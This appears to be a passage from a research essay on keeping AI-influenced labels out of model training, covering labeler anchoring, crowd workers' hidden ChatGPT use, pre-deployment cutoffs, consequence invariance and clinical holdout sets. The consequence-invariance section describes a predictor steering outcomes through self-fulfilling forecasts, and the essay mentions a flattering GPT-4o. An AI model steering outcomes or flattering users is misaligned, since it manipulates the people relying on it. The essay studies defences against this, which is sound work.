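A guide that experts revise in this way depends on the answers it will score. Chen and colleagues tested their guides on answers from three models of different sizes and flagged those that failed to rank the models as expected. Experts checked repairs made with the help of an AI tool, and the team dropped questions whose guides still separated the models poorly. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it makes the final set of questions and guides depend on how models answer. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) goes further by adding criteria throughout training, based on comparisons of the model's answers. A developer who wants both good criteria and independence could have experts practice on one set of questions with answers to look at, then write and lock the guides for a different set without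 seeing answers.

### What a suggestion does to a label

Hiding the assistant's answer from labelers helps only if seeing it would change their labels. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, workers who saw only the quote chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4, now an old model, had suggested. Workers who also saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81–87% of them, depending on the display. So workers would have chosen about 40 of every 100 suggested tags anyway, and they chose another 41 to 47 because they saw the suggestions.

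This changed what the data appeared to show. The tag for people who based their vaccine decisions on data went from 4 quotes to 19. GPT-4's F1 score, which measures the match between two sets of labels and is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels served as the answer key. Workers also took longer with the suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per annotation instead of 54, though some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

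AI suggestions influence experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A formula fitted to the second set of estimates gives a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, which is the feedback strength in the terms used earlier. Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert who had first put the image on the correct side of a 25% threshold followed the AI to the wrong side, and in 29 the AI moved the expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

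The weight of 0.44 is probably too high. An expert who estimates the same image twice rarely gives the same number. If her first estimate was much too low, her second will tend to be higher. When the AI is roughly right, this brings her closer to its estimate even if she never sees it. Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI. To separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence, the experiment would have needed a group that repeated the task without the AI.

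The two weights add up to almost exactly 1, which is the harmless case in Hardt's model. If every label came from experts anchored in this way, each retraining would leave 44% of the previous error, and only 9% would remain after three rounds, so anchoring would delay the correction of a mistake but not prevent it. Anchoring can do more harm when yes-or-no tags are decided by majority vote. About 60% of GPT-4's suggestions lacked a majority when people worked alone, but most of these won one once people saw the suggestions. If the next model learns and suggests the same tags, and the next workers accept them, the error never shrinks.

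Labelers are also better at catching some mistakes than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They rejected fewer figures when they had to correct each one they rejected. People with favorable views of AI let more errors through, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well participants would have done without one.

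*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) concludes that hints from a model had a negligible influence on annotators labeling hate speech in posts that combined text and images. It bases this on the annotators' agreement, which was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But similar agreement doesn't show that the hints left the labels unchanged, because a hint that moves every annotator from "harmless" to "hateful" on the same posts leaves them agreeing as much as before. *JABER* (2026) makes the same point about quality control in general, noting that high agreement can come from a bias that all the annotators share.

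*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) examines what happens when the labels used to measure accuracy may share the AI's errors. In the study, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without help from an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. Scored against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays again without seeing the old labels, the AI's output or one another's grades, and met afterward to settle disagreements. They judged 23 of the 50 images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, the AI's help raised the students' accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

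A real gain is harder to detect with fewer images, so the AI may still have helped. But half of the apparent benefit depended on who wrote the reference labels. Labels from people who never see the AI's answer can also be noisy. Before their meeting, the three readers' agreement on whether a knee had arthritis was only 0.38 on the scale from 0 to 1.

### How often labelers ask an assistant themselves

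A developer can hide the deployed answer, but the assistant can still influence the label if the labeler opens it in another tab. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), an early study of this problem, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a language model to summarize research abstracts.

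A follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested countermeasures on 720 workers at Prolific, a platform that caters to researchers. The estimated rate of language model use was 27.6% with no countermeasure and 24.0% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use one. It was 21.5% when the abstract they were summarizing appeared as an image, which they could not copy as text, and 15.9% with both measures. However, workers who received the request kept fewer of the abstract's essential terms in their summaries. Of 31 workers who had left clear traces of AI use, only 11 admitted it when asked afterward.

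The newest measurement is much more reassuring. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with the 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases. The histories don't include other companies' assistants, which three-quarters of these people also used, so the true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

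The old and new figures can both be right, because summarizing an abstract is the kind of job people hand to an assistant. The rate also depends on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. In the earlier example with 26 companies, a leak share of 1% produces a final error of 0.3%, while a share of 84% produces an error of about 50%.

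When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. Keystroke records were missing for 14% of responses, perhaps because those participants had switched off the page's monitoring. When participants on Prolific were asked not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, but a difference that small could be chance.

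Choosing the right workers looks more promising. Removing the 5% who used ChatGPT most would cut the rate in Sehgal and colleagues' data from 1.00% to 0.40%. Workers currently have little reason to avoid using AI. The data include 60 assisted submissions to studies that explicitly banned it, and the researchers paid for all of them. Some researchers also knowingly keep AI-written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed people who collect free-text answers from crowd workers, and about one in seven of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses kept them without special treatment.

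Comparisons are no safer than written answers in this respect. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not cover.

### Labelers who use the assistant every day

Suppose a programmer at a locked workstation with no internet connection is asked which library a beginner should learn, and she writes "A". She has not seen the deployed assistant's sealed answer, and her label would be the same if that answer were different, so the label has answer-level independence. But for a year the assistant has recommended A to her and installed it in her projects, and she now knows A far better than B. If the assistant had favored B all year, she might well have written "B". Her label therefore lacks model-level independence, and a more secure workstation would not change that.

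Many labelers are in a similar position. In Sehgal and colleagues' survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least once a week. OpenAI could limit recruitment to the rest, but people who avoid assistants probably differ from those who use them in other ways, including how they judge AI answers. They also read and talk to people who use assistants, which indirectly exposes them to some of the same influence on language and opinion. A company with few users can more easily hire people who have never tried its product. Their labels would come close to model-level independence but would not be AI-free, since most of these labelers will have used a competitor's assistant.

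This matters for recommendations, forecasts and questions of taste, where the labeler has to rely mostly on her past experience, but it matters little for a sum such as 4,817 + 2,964, which anyone can check.

### A protocol with a comparison group

A developer could combine these precautions as follows:

1. Draw questions at random from recent use, remove personal details, and retrieve or generate the deployed model's answers. Store each answer with a time stamp and a cryptographic fingerprint, where neither labelers nor their supervisors can open it.
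2. Recruit people with a checkable work history. Ask about their use of assistants in a longer questionnaire, so that applicants can't tell which reply gets them the job.
3. Divide them at random into two groups. One sees only the question. The other, the duplicate group, sees the question and the deployed answer. Both get the same instructions, time and pay.
4. Seat everyone at controlled workstations with a calculator and saved copies of reference works, but no assistant and no open web, since search engines may show AI-written answers above their results.
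5. After the last question, with payment guaranteed, ask which assistants each person uses, how often, and whether they remember an AI answer to any of the questions.
6. Lock all the labels, then open the sealed answers and compare the groups. Train only on labels from the group that did not see the deployed answer.

The last question will miss many labelers who have used AI. When Sehgal and colleagues asked Prolific workers directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. But if 68% of the weekly ChatGPT users among them had done so, as in the observed group, the true figure would be at least 43%. The replies are more useful for comparing groups of labelers than for deciding which labelers to trust.

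The difference between the two groups measures the effect of seeing the answer. Suppose each group answers 1,000 questions on which the assistant recommends an established library over a newer one. If the first group recommends the established library 45% of the time and the duplicate group 60%, the influence is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 14, and the developer could barely tell the difference from chance. For numerical questions, the developer can learn more by showing the duplicate group figures that are randomly a little higher or lower than the real answer. The slope of the labels against the figures shown is the feedback strength. This estimate avoids the problem that probably inflates the one from the pathology experiment.

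The comparison can't detect influence that the assistant had on both groups before they started labeling. If people who had never encountered an assistant would recommend the established library 38% of the time, the total influence is 22 points, and the comparison detects only 15 of them. Within the first group, a gap between heavy and light users of the assistant would hint at the rest, though these people may differ for other reasons. A developer could avoid that problem by paying a randomly chosen half of the recruits to stop using the assistant for some weeks beforehand, but this would detect only effects that fade within those weeks.

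Planted questions can show whether the separation has failed. The developer includes some questions that the deployed assistant gets wrong in a distinctive way, such as by answering 7,681 for the sum above. If people who were not supposed to see the assistant's answers give the same wrong answer, an answer has leaked. Xu and Malkin found a milder version of this test when they asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

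### What held-out labels cost

If labelers earn $50 an hour and spend 30 minutes on a reference answer but three minutes on a comparison, 10,000 reference answers cost $250,000 and 10,000 comparisons cost $25,000. This tenfold difference explains much of the appeal of comparisons, even though they don't meet the standard.

These are round assumptions, and published figures for other kinds of labeling vary widely. Clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) averaged 17.7 minutes per accepted scoring guide. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), experts did 96 banking, consulting and law tasks from scratch, averaging 1.37 hours each. Chen and colleagues paid each legal expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question for a reference answer and guide, and used three experts per question. The table applies these figures to 10,000 items. The $15 for taggers is the hourly rate Xu and Malkin paid,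 and the $100 for APEX-Agents is an assumption.

| Task | Time or pay per item | Cost of 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging a short quote (Schroeder and colleagues) | 54 seconds at $15 an hour | $2,300 |
| Clinical scoring guide (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*) | 17.7 minutes at $100 an hour | $295,000 |
| Legal reference answer and guide, one expert (Chen and colleagues) | $44.10–73.50 | $441,000–735,000 |
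| Professional task from scratch (*APEX-Agents*) | 1.37 hours at $100 an hour | $1.4 million |
| Legal reference answer and guide, three experts (Chen and colleagues) | about $177 | $1.8 million |

Harder material takes even more time. For *ProfBench* (2025), experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, which included inventing it, writing 15 to 60 criteria and scoring three models' answers.

A guide written by any model is not AI-free, and if the deployed model writes it, that model sets the standard for its successor. Using a model is still very tempting. In the clinical study, a guide written by an OpenAI model cost $0.02 instead of $29.50, and the researchers report that systems ranked much the same with these guides as with the clinicians' guides.

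A cheaper compromise is to use clean labels as an audit. For $25,000, a developer could buy 1,000 reference answers and use them to check whether 10,000 comparisons lean toward the deployed assistant's views. The duplicate group is also affordable, since repeating 1,000 of the 10,000 references with the deployed answer shown adds only a tenth to the bill.

### When unaided people can't supply the label

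Keeping AI away from labelers can make their labels less accurate. In the pathology experiment, the experts' average error without time pressure was 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 with the AI. Averaging the labels of several people who worked alone can offset this loss, because their separate errors partly cancel out, while an error they all took from the same AI would remain.

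Suppose experts working alone are typically off by 15 points, with independent errors, and the AI is off by 10 on one image. If the experts see the AI's estimate and move 44% of the way toward it, a single expert is typically off by 9.5 points instead of 15. The average of eight experts is typically off by 5.3 points with or without the AI's estimate. With 20 experts, the average is typically off by 3.4 points without the estimate and 4.8 with it. Independent labels are more accurate only if the developer can pay for enough of them and the experts don't share a bias of their own.

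Adding labelers doesn't help when none of them can do the task. If a model writes better proofs or legal briefs than any available expert, training it on the experts' reference answers makes it worse. Comparing finished answers is easier than writing one, so experts' comparisons remain useful after their own answers stop helping. But raters who are wrong more often than chance, as in the question-answering experiment above, don't provide a useful signal, and their errors favor answers that sound convincing.

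One reply is to give people more time, as Christiano's scheme for human supervision does, and another is to break the job into small pieces. A lawyer who couldn't write the best possible brief may still be able to check whether each cited case exists and supports the claim. Scoring guides work this way, but they can only reward qualities an expert thought of in advance.

Other replies use AI to help the human judge. A second system can point out errors to the rater, or two systems can argue opposite sides in front of her, a method called debate. These methods might keep human judgment useful for longer, but the label still depends on what the models wrote, as it does in ordinary comparisons. For more independence, the expert can write her reference answer with help from another company's assistant that sees only the question. Her label then involves AI but still doesn't depend on the sealed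 answer. It also loses model-level independence if the other assistant was trained on the deployed one's text.

Some tasks don't need a human judge. A program can run code against tests or check a formal proof line by line, even if no unaided person could have written the code or proof. A developer can score a forecast once the outcome is known, and recording the outcome takes no expertise, though people who read the forecast may have changed what happened.

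## Using only labels fixed before deployment

An assistant's answer cannot change a label that was recorded earlier. No other defense offers as strong a guarantee, because this one requires only that the dates be correct. It doesn't depend on how well the developer can recognize AI text or on whether labelers are honest about their habits.

### Three ways to fix a label early

The simplest way is to train only on text written before a cutoff date. If a model goes into use in March 2026 and its successor trains only on text from before March, nobody can have copied that text from the model or written it under the model's influence. The text also can't have gaps left by people who asked the model instead of posting on a forum.

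A developer can also build a sealed question bank. People write and answer a set of questions, and the developer locks both away before releasing the model. Giving an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers lets the developer prove later that no label has changed.

The remaining option is to label incoming questions before their answers go out. The system generates an answer but holds it back until a labeler has written her own and her label is locked. This gives the developer labels for the questions people are asking now, which an old corpus can't provide. But the user has to wait, so this suits a small sample of slow jobs, such as research reports, better than ordinary chat.

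Labeling incoming questions also gives a weaker guarantee than a cutoff or a bank that predates the model's release, which gives model-level independence. Each label is fixed before the model answers that question, but the labeler may have been using the model for months, so her label has only answer-level independence.

### Before which assistant?

All three practices protect a label only from answers released after it. A model released in 2026 can't have influenced a blog post from 2025, but the post's writer may have spent that year reading answers from the model's predecessor. If the predecessor mistakenly recommended library A and its users then praised A online, a 2026 model with a cutoff of December 2025 still learns the mistake from that praise, even though every label is older than the model.

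AI-free text therefore has to come from before assistants were widely used. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year from January 2019 to February 2023, then by 4.6 points a year until January 2025. The end of October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, is a reasonable cutoff. A developer who uses it in December 2026 gives up four years of text.

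Plenty of older text remains. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour et al., 2025) processed 114 monthly Common Crawl copies of the web, dated May 2013 to July 2024, into 29 trillion tokens. Most of these tokens predate ChatGPT, although many pages recur from month to month.

### How far to trust a date

Web pages change after publication, often without a new date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. They searched Google for pages from before each question opened, and had a language model check the results for later information. A third of the 38,879 pages contained later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. The rates were higher with DuckDuckGo, at 81% and 55%.

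One result was a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, that listed launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article with no later information in its own text, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as its last update and described Finland joining NATO in 2023. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs because the pages had had longer to change. Of the pages for questions from 2021, 46% contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. A random sample of the web would probably leak less, since a search engine picks pages relevant to the question. But the date tags discussed earlier would have the same errors if they came from the pages themselves.

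The safer date to use is the day an archive copied the page. A copy made in October 2022 cannot contain text from 2023, whatever the live page shows now. A copy made in 2026 may well contain old text, but rejecting it only wastes clean data. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such frozen copies, though they didn't test them.

Later influence can still get in when the developer processes the copies. Li and colleagues left out a standard quality filter because its classifier was trained on pages from every month, so later pages would have affected which earlier ones it kept.

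A strict cutoff is hard to enforce, as models trained on very old text show. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931 that nevertheless learned about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany, because the filter for anachronisms missed some material. Later text can get in through misdated documents, or through newer introductions and footnotes in old books.

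An AI assistant's influence can also enter during tuning. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge their model's answers during preference tuning, and after this stage a smaller version of the model answered in listicles. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter and limited their reference answers to words from a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". But Claude Opus still wrote the instructions for the first 1,000 examples, and a language model helped choose which examples to keep. A developer who pretrains on text from 2022 and then tunes on comparisons from 2026 has AI-free labels only in pretraining.

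Some leaks are easy to detect by asking the model about events after its cutoff, since a correct answer suggests a leak. Luo and colleagues test for such leaks with 1,744 questions about events between 1700 and 2025. The test works for datable facts, but not for an opinion about library A that leaked in from 2024, because it would look like any other opinion.

### Consequence invariance

A developer can obey a date cutoff and still let deployment influence the model. Suppose it trains five candidates on text from 2022, gives each to some users in 2026, and keeps the one they like best. Every label is from 2022, but the developer used reactions from 2026 to choose the model.

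Consequence invariance, a rule from Bengio and colleagues, requires that the training objective, the updates to the model, and the choice of checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior. The prior is the set of probabilities the system starts with before it sees any data. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o on live users would break the rule if its result counted toward the decision to release the model. Cursor's practice of turning users' responses into rewards would also break it.

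LawZero, which is developing the Scientist AI proposal, illustrates the danger in its plain-language account, *The Case for Scientist AI*. A footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup wants to predict the result. He can make his prediction come true by saying that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. If training never rewards a predictor for what its forecasts bring about, it does not push the predictor to learn this strategy.

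The formal version uses relabelings of the future. Let σ be a relabeling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, and let σQ be the predictor Q after the same swap. Training has to satisfy two conditions:

J(Q) = J(σQ)

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

J is the objective, and ν is the probability that training moves from one version of the predictor to the next. If J gave a predictor a higher score because its forecasts tended to produce heads, swapping heads and tails would change that score, which would violate the first condition.

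Bengio and colleagues give an example in which requiring accurate forecasts does not stop a predictor from steering the outcome. A marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is to the left of +10 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. But this means pushing right at both −5 and +5. A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically has to push in opposite directions at those two points, so it cannot steer to +10. It could still steer to zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that the condition on training is hard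 to verify from a model's behavior.

The bigger gap for deployment influence, as noted earlier, is that a developer can follow the rule in every training run and still add the effects of deployment to the data for the next one.

In the simulation with 26 companies, keeping the clean records in the training data would delay the drift in predictions but not prevent it. (This calculation is not in the paper.) Suppose the first dataset records a company's baseline profit of 6, and every later run keeps all the old data and adds an equal amount collected after people read the latest forecast. The first model predicts 6 and the profit becomes 7.8, so the second model predicts the average, 6.9. The next two predict 7.38 and 7.69. After ten additions the prediction is 8.59, and it slowly approaches 10.5, the same limit as when the developer trains only on the newest data.

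The calculation assumes a model that predicts the average label, but Bengio and colleagues want their model to treat each published forecast as a cause and to estimate what would happen if nobody published one. A model that did this correctly would output 6. To learn this, however, the model needs unread cases to compare with the read ones, and the clean early records can provide them only as long as baselines don't change. The paper suggests creating small situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. Otherwise, the developer can leave out all data from after deployment and accept that the model will go out of date.

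### What goes out of date

Li and colleagues measured how fast this happens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the oldest monthly copy of the web, updated it month by month, and tested the successive versions on text from every period. The table shows their results for one updating method, converted to perplexity relative to a model trained on all the data up to July 2024. Higher numbers mean worse predictions.

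| Test text | Around the model's own month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| News sites | −0.2% | +10.3% |
| Wikipedia pages | +0.9% | +5.9% |
| Answers on Stack Overflow | +7.7% | +17.4% |
| Documentation for PyTorch | +7.3% | +23.9% |
| Documentation for NumPy | +4.0% | +4.4% |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | −1.9% | −1.7% |

Knowledge of mathematics hardly goes out of date, and neither does knowledge of NumPy, whose earliest form dates from the 1990s. Knowledge of PyTorch, a machine-learning library from 2016 that has changed quickly, goes out of date fastest. A cutoff therefore does little harm on questions like 4,817 + 2,964 but a lot on questions about software libraries, where the assistant's influence is also most worrying. The figures for later months average over gaps from a month to more than ten years, so they don't show how much performance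 a model loses in any one year.

On general web text, the updating method in the table, which mixes half new text with half old, performed about as well as retraining from scratch every two years and needed 2.6 times less computation. So developers don't have to let a model become outdated to save computation. But every monthly update adds text from after the previous version's release.

A training cutoff seems to reduce general ability less than knowledge of recent facts. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, all competitive with other open models of similar size. The pre-1931 model did worse than a twin trained on modern web pages with the same amount of computation, but about half the gap disappeared when Levine and colleagues removed questions that made no sense in 1930. They suspect that scanning errors explain part of the rest. Both problems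 should be much smaller for a 2022 cutoff.

Labels fixed before deployment can become outdated. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) checked the reference answers in three sets of questions about changing facts. Of the errors they found, 76% were answers that were correct when written but had since become wrong. Training on such a label would teach the model something false, even though no later model influenced the label.

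### Search restores some facts and some AI text

A developer can keep the training text old and let the assistant look up current documents. In tests by Hu and colleagues on the same questions, web search helped every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
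| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% |

Newer models may do better, and experts made some of the questions hard on purpose by revising them until leading models failed. The two best models struggled mostly with using their search results. They often found a page with the right answer but then followed an outdated or irrelevant page that contradicted it. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested much older models and found that their accuracy on questions about daily news kept falling over time even when they could retrieve articles.

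Search also exposes the assistant to the text that the cutoff kept out. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detector classed about 16% of the sources they cited as AI-generated. Druck and Smith's much higher figure for ChatGPT may partly reflect their questions, which mainly asked for comparisons of products, places and other things that attract a lot of marketing. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, warn that AI-written pages could come to dominate search results, which would reduce the variety of sources and make it easier for poor or malicious pages to get through.

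The old training labels are unaffected when the assistant reads AI-written pages during a search, because it isn't being trained on those pages. But the AI text reaches new labels if the developer uses the assistant's search-based answers as reference answers in tuning. Limiting the search to archived pages from before the cutoff would keep AI text out, but the search would no longer find current facts.

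### A sealed bank wears out

A bank has to stay secret to be useful as a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 public benchmarks and found base models that could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some scores fell substantially and the ranking of models changed. The original scores had partly measured memory, even though the labels were still clean.

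Even a secret bank becomes less reliable with use, because every score reveals a little about the labels. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 systems each had a true success rate of 70% and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 86% on those tasks by luck alone. Real entries resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but a developer who keeps the top scorer is still partly selecting for luck.

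A larger bank solves this if the developer chooses all the models before seeing any scores. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,050 questions are enough to measure one model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 5,900 are enough for 1,000 models at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that this reasoning fails when the developer uses earlier scores to decide what to build next, because the later models then depend on the bank. In the extreme case, somebody who changes one yes-or-no answer at a time and sees the exact score after each change can work out every label.

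In practice, the damage has often been modest. The same paper cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. It also cites repeats of image-recognition benchmarks with fresh data, in which accuracy shifted but the models' ranking largely held. One remedy, called the Ladder, is to report a new best score only when it beats the old one by a clear margin. A developer can also reserve part of the bank and use it only once per release. If the chosen model does clearly better on the regularly used part than on the reserve, the regular part is no longer a reliable test.

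Replacing an AI-free bank is difficult because, except on checkable questions such as sums, the new labels would come from people who have lived with assistants for four years. For the library question, no bank can contain next year's usage figures. Clean labels for new outcomes require cases that the deployed answer never reached, and withholding the answer at random is meant to supply those cases.

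## Withholding the answer in a random share of cases

A holdout set is a random group of cases in which people receive no answer from the model. The outcomes of these cases become the labels for the next version. This is the erasure rule in a form that a hospital or a company can use, and only this one of the four defenses can provide outcomes that are both recent and free of the answer's direct effect. For example, text written in 2022 can't show which library programmers would choose in 2027 without the assistant's advice, so a developer who wants to know can withhold the advice from some programmers that year and record what they choose.

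Medicine has the fullest theory of holdout sets, because medical predictions are meant to change the outcomes they predict.

### Why refitting spoils a useful risk score

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to fall ill, so that doctors can treat those at greatest risk. Suppose that without treatment, 20 of every 100 patients with high blood pressure would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A score flags these patients, their doctors prescribe drugs, and only 12 have a heart attack or stroke. If the hospital then refits the score to its latest records, it will put their risk at 12%, and doctors will see less reason to prescribe the drugs that lowered it.

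In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023) distinguish between a patient's risk when doctors have no score and the risk when they use one. Doctors need the first to decide whom to treat, but once the score is in use, the records show the second. Repeatedly refitting the model can produce a stable score without solving this problem. In one example, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score can settle at 30%. At that score, doctors treat her just enough to make 30% correct, but less intensively than her untreated risk calls for.

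The hospital has to withhold the score for a random share of patients. It can't rely instead on patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors left them untreated for a reason, often a low score. Their outcomes are therefore a poor guide to what would happen to untreated patients with high scores.

### How large the holdout should be

A small holdout gives the next score too little data, and a large one leaves many people without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost of a holdout of n people as

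ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

N is the total number of people, of whom n are in the holdout and N − n later receive the refitted score. k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, such as the chance of falling ill. k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose doctor uses a score fitted to n held-out people. It falls as n grows, but each additional person improves the score less than the one before. The best holdout size is reached when holding out one more person raises that person's expected cost by as much as it lowers the total cost for everyone else.

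If the score's avoidable error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so that k₂(n) = c + a/n, setting the slope of ℓ to zero gives a best holdout size of √(aN / (k₁ − c)). If the number of people N quadruples, the best holdout size only doubles, so the share of people in the holdout halves.

The worked example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score called ASPRE to choose whom to treat. In the example, the 10% of women with the highest scores get aspirin. The region has 80,000 pregnancies a year and the score is refit every five years, so N is about 400,000. The best holdout is 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% interval of 8,103 to 12,438. The expected number of cases over five years is 8,172.

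A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with data, gives a best holdout size of 13,313 women, with 8,164 expected cases. The two methods' answers differ by 3,000 women but only eight cases, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward a larger holdout, because expected harm can rise much faster below the best size than above it.

The paper's figures also allow an estimate of how many extra cases the holdout would cause among the women in it. The paper gives two slightly different values for k₁, 2.2% and 2.35%, which would mean 8,800 or 9,400 cases if nobody had the score. The 10,271 women in the holdout would have about 17 or 32 more cases than if their doctors had used the score. These counts are only illustrative, because the researchers had no access to the original patient data and estimated the learning curve from synthetic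 data. Their formula also seems to contain an error. According to the text, aspirin leaves 63% of the risk, but the formula leaves 37%, which exaggerates the benefit of identifying the right women to treat.

### What the theorems prove

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare holdouts with the alternatives as the population grows. N is the number of people per unit of time, and excess harm is the harm beyond what a perfect score would leave. The main assumptions are that the true risk drifts enough to matter but without sudden jumps, that a score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, and that the excess harm per person is proportional to that squared error.

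With a holdout, the total cost can then grow as slowly as N^(2/3), because the error shrinks as the population grows. If the hospital never updates the score, or refits it to patients whose treatment the score influenced, the error never goes away and harms every additional person, so the cost grows at least in proportion to N. When the population grows by a factor of 1,000, the cost can grow by as little as a factor of 100 with a holdout, compared with at least 1,000 under either alternative. The cost also grows at least in proportion to N under any other method that remains even slightly wrong on average.

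For the total loss to grow only as N^(2/3), the hospital must also refit more often as the population grows. If it refits about N^(1/3) times a year and holds out about N^(1/3) people each time, about N^(2/3) people a year get no score. For the others, nearly N of them, the error is about N^(−1/3) each, which again adds up to about N^(2/3). Drift between refits adds a similar amount. If the interval between refits is fixed, drift alone makes the loss proportional to N, even with a holdout. The holdout is still nearly as good as an ideal procedure that gets the same clean data without withholding any scores.

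An AI developer can't always shorten the interval. Usage figures for next year take a year to arrive, however many users the assistant has.

### The ethical objection

A doctor who withholds a useful score from some patients without asking them appears to be failing those patients. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard defense of drug trials, that nobody yet knows whether the new treatment is better, doesn't apply here. If the score doesn't help, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the patients in the holdout miss the benefit.

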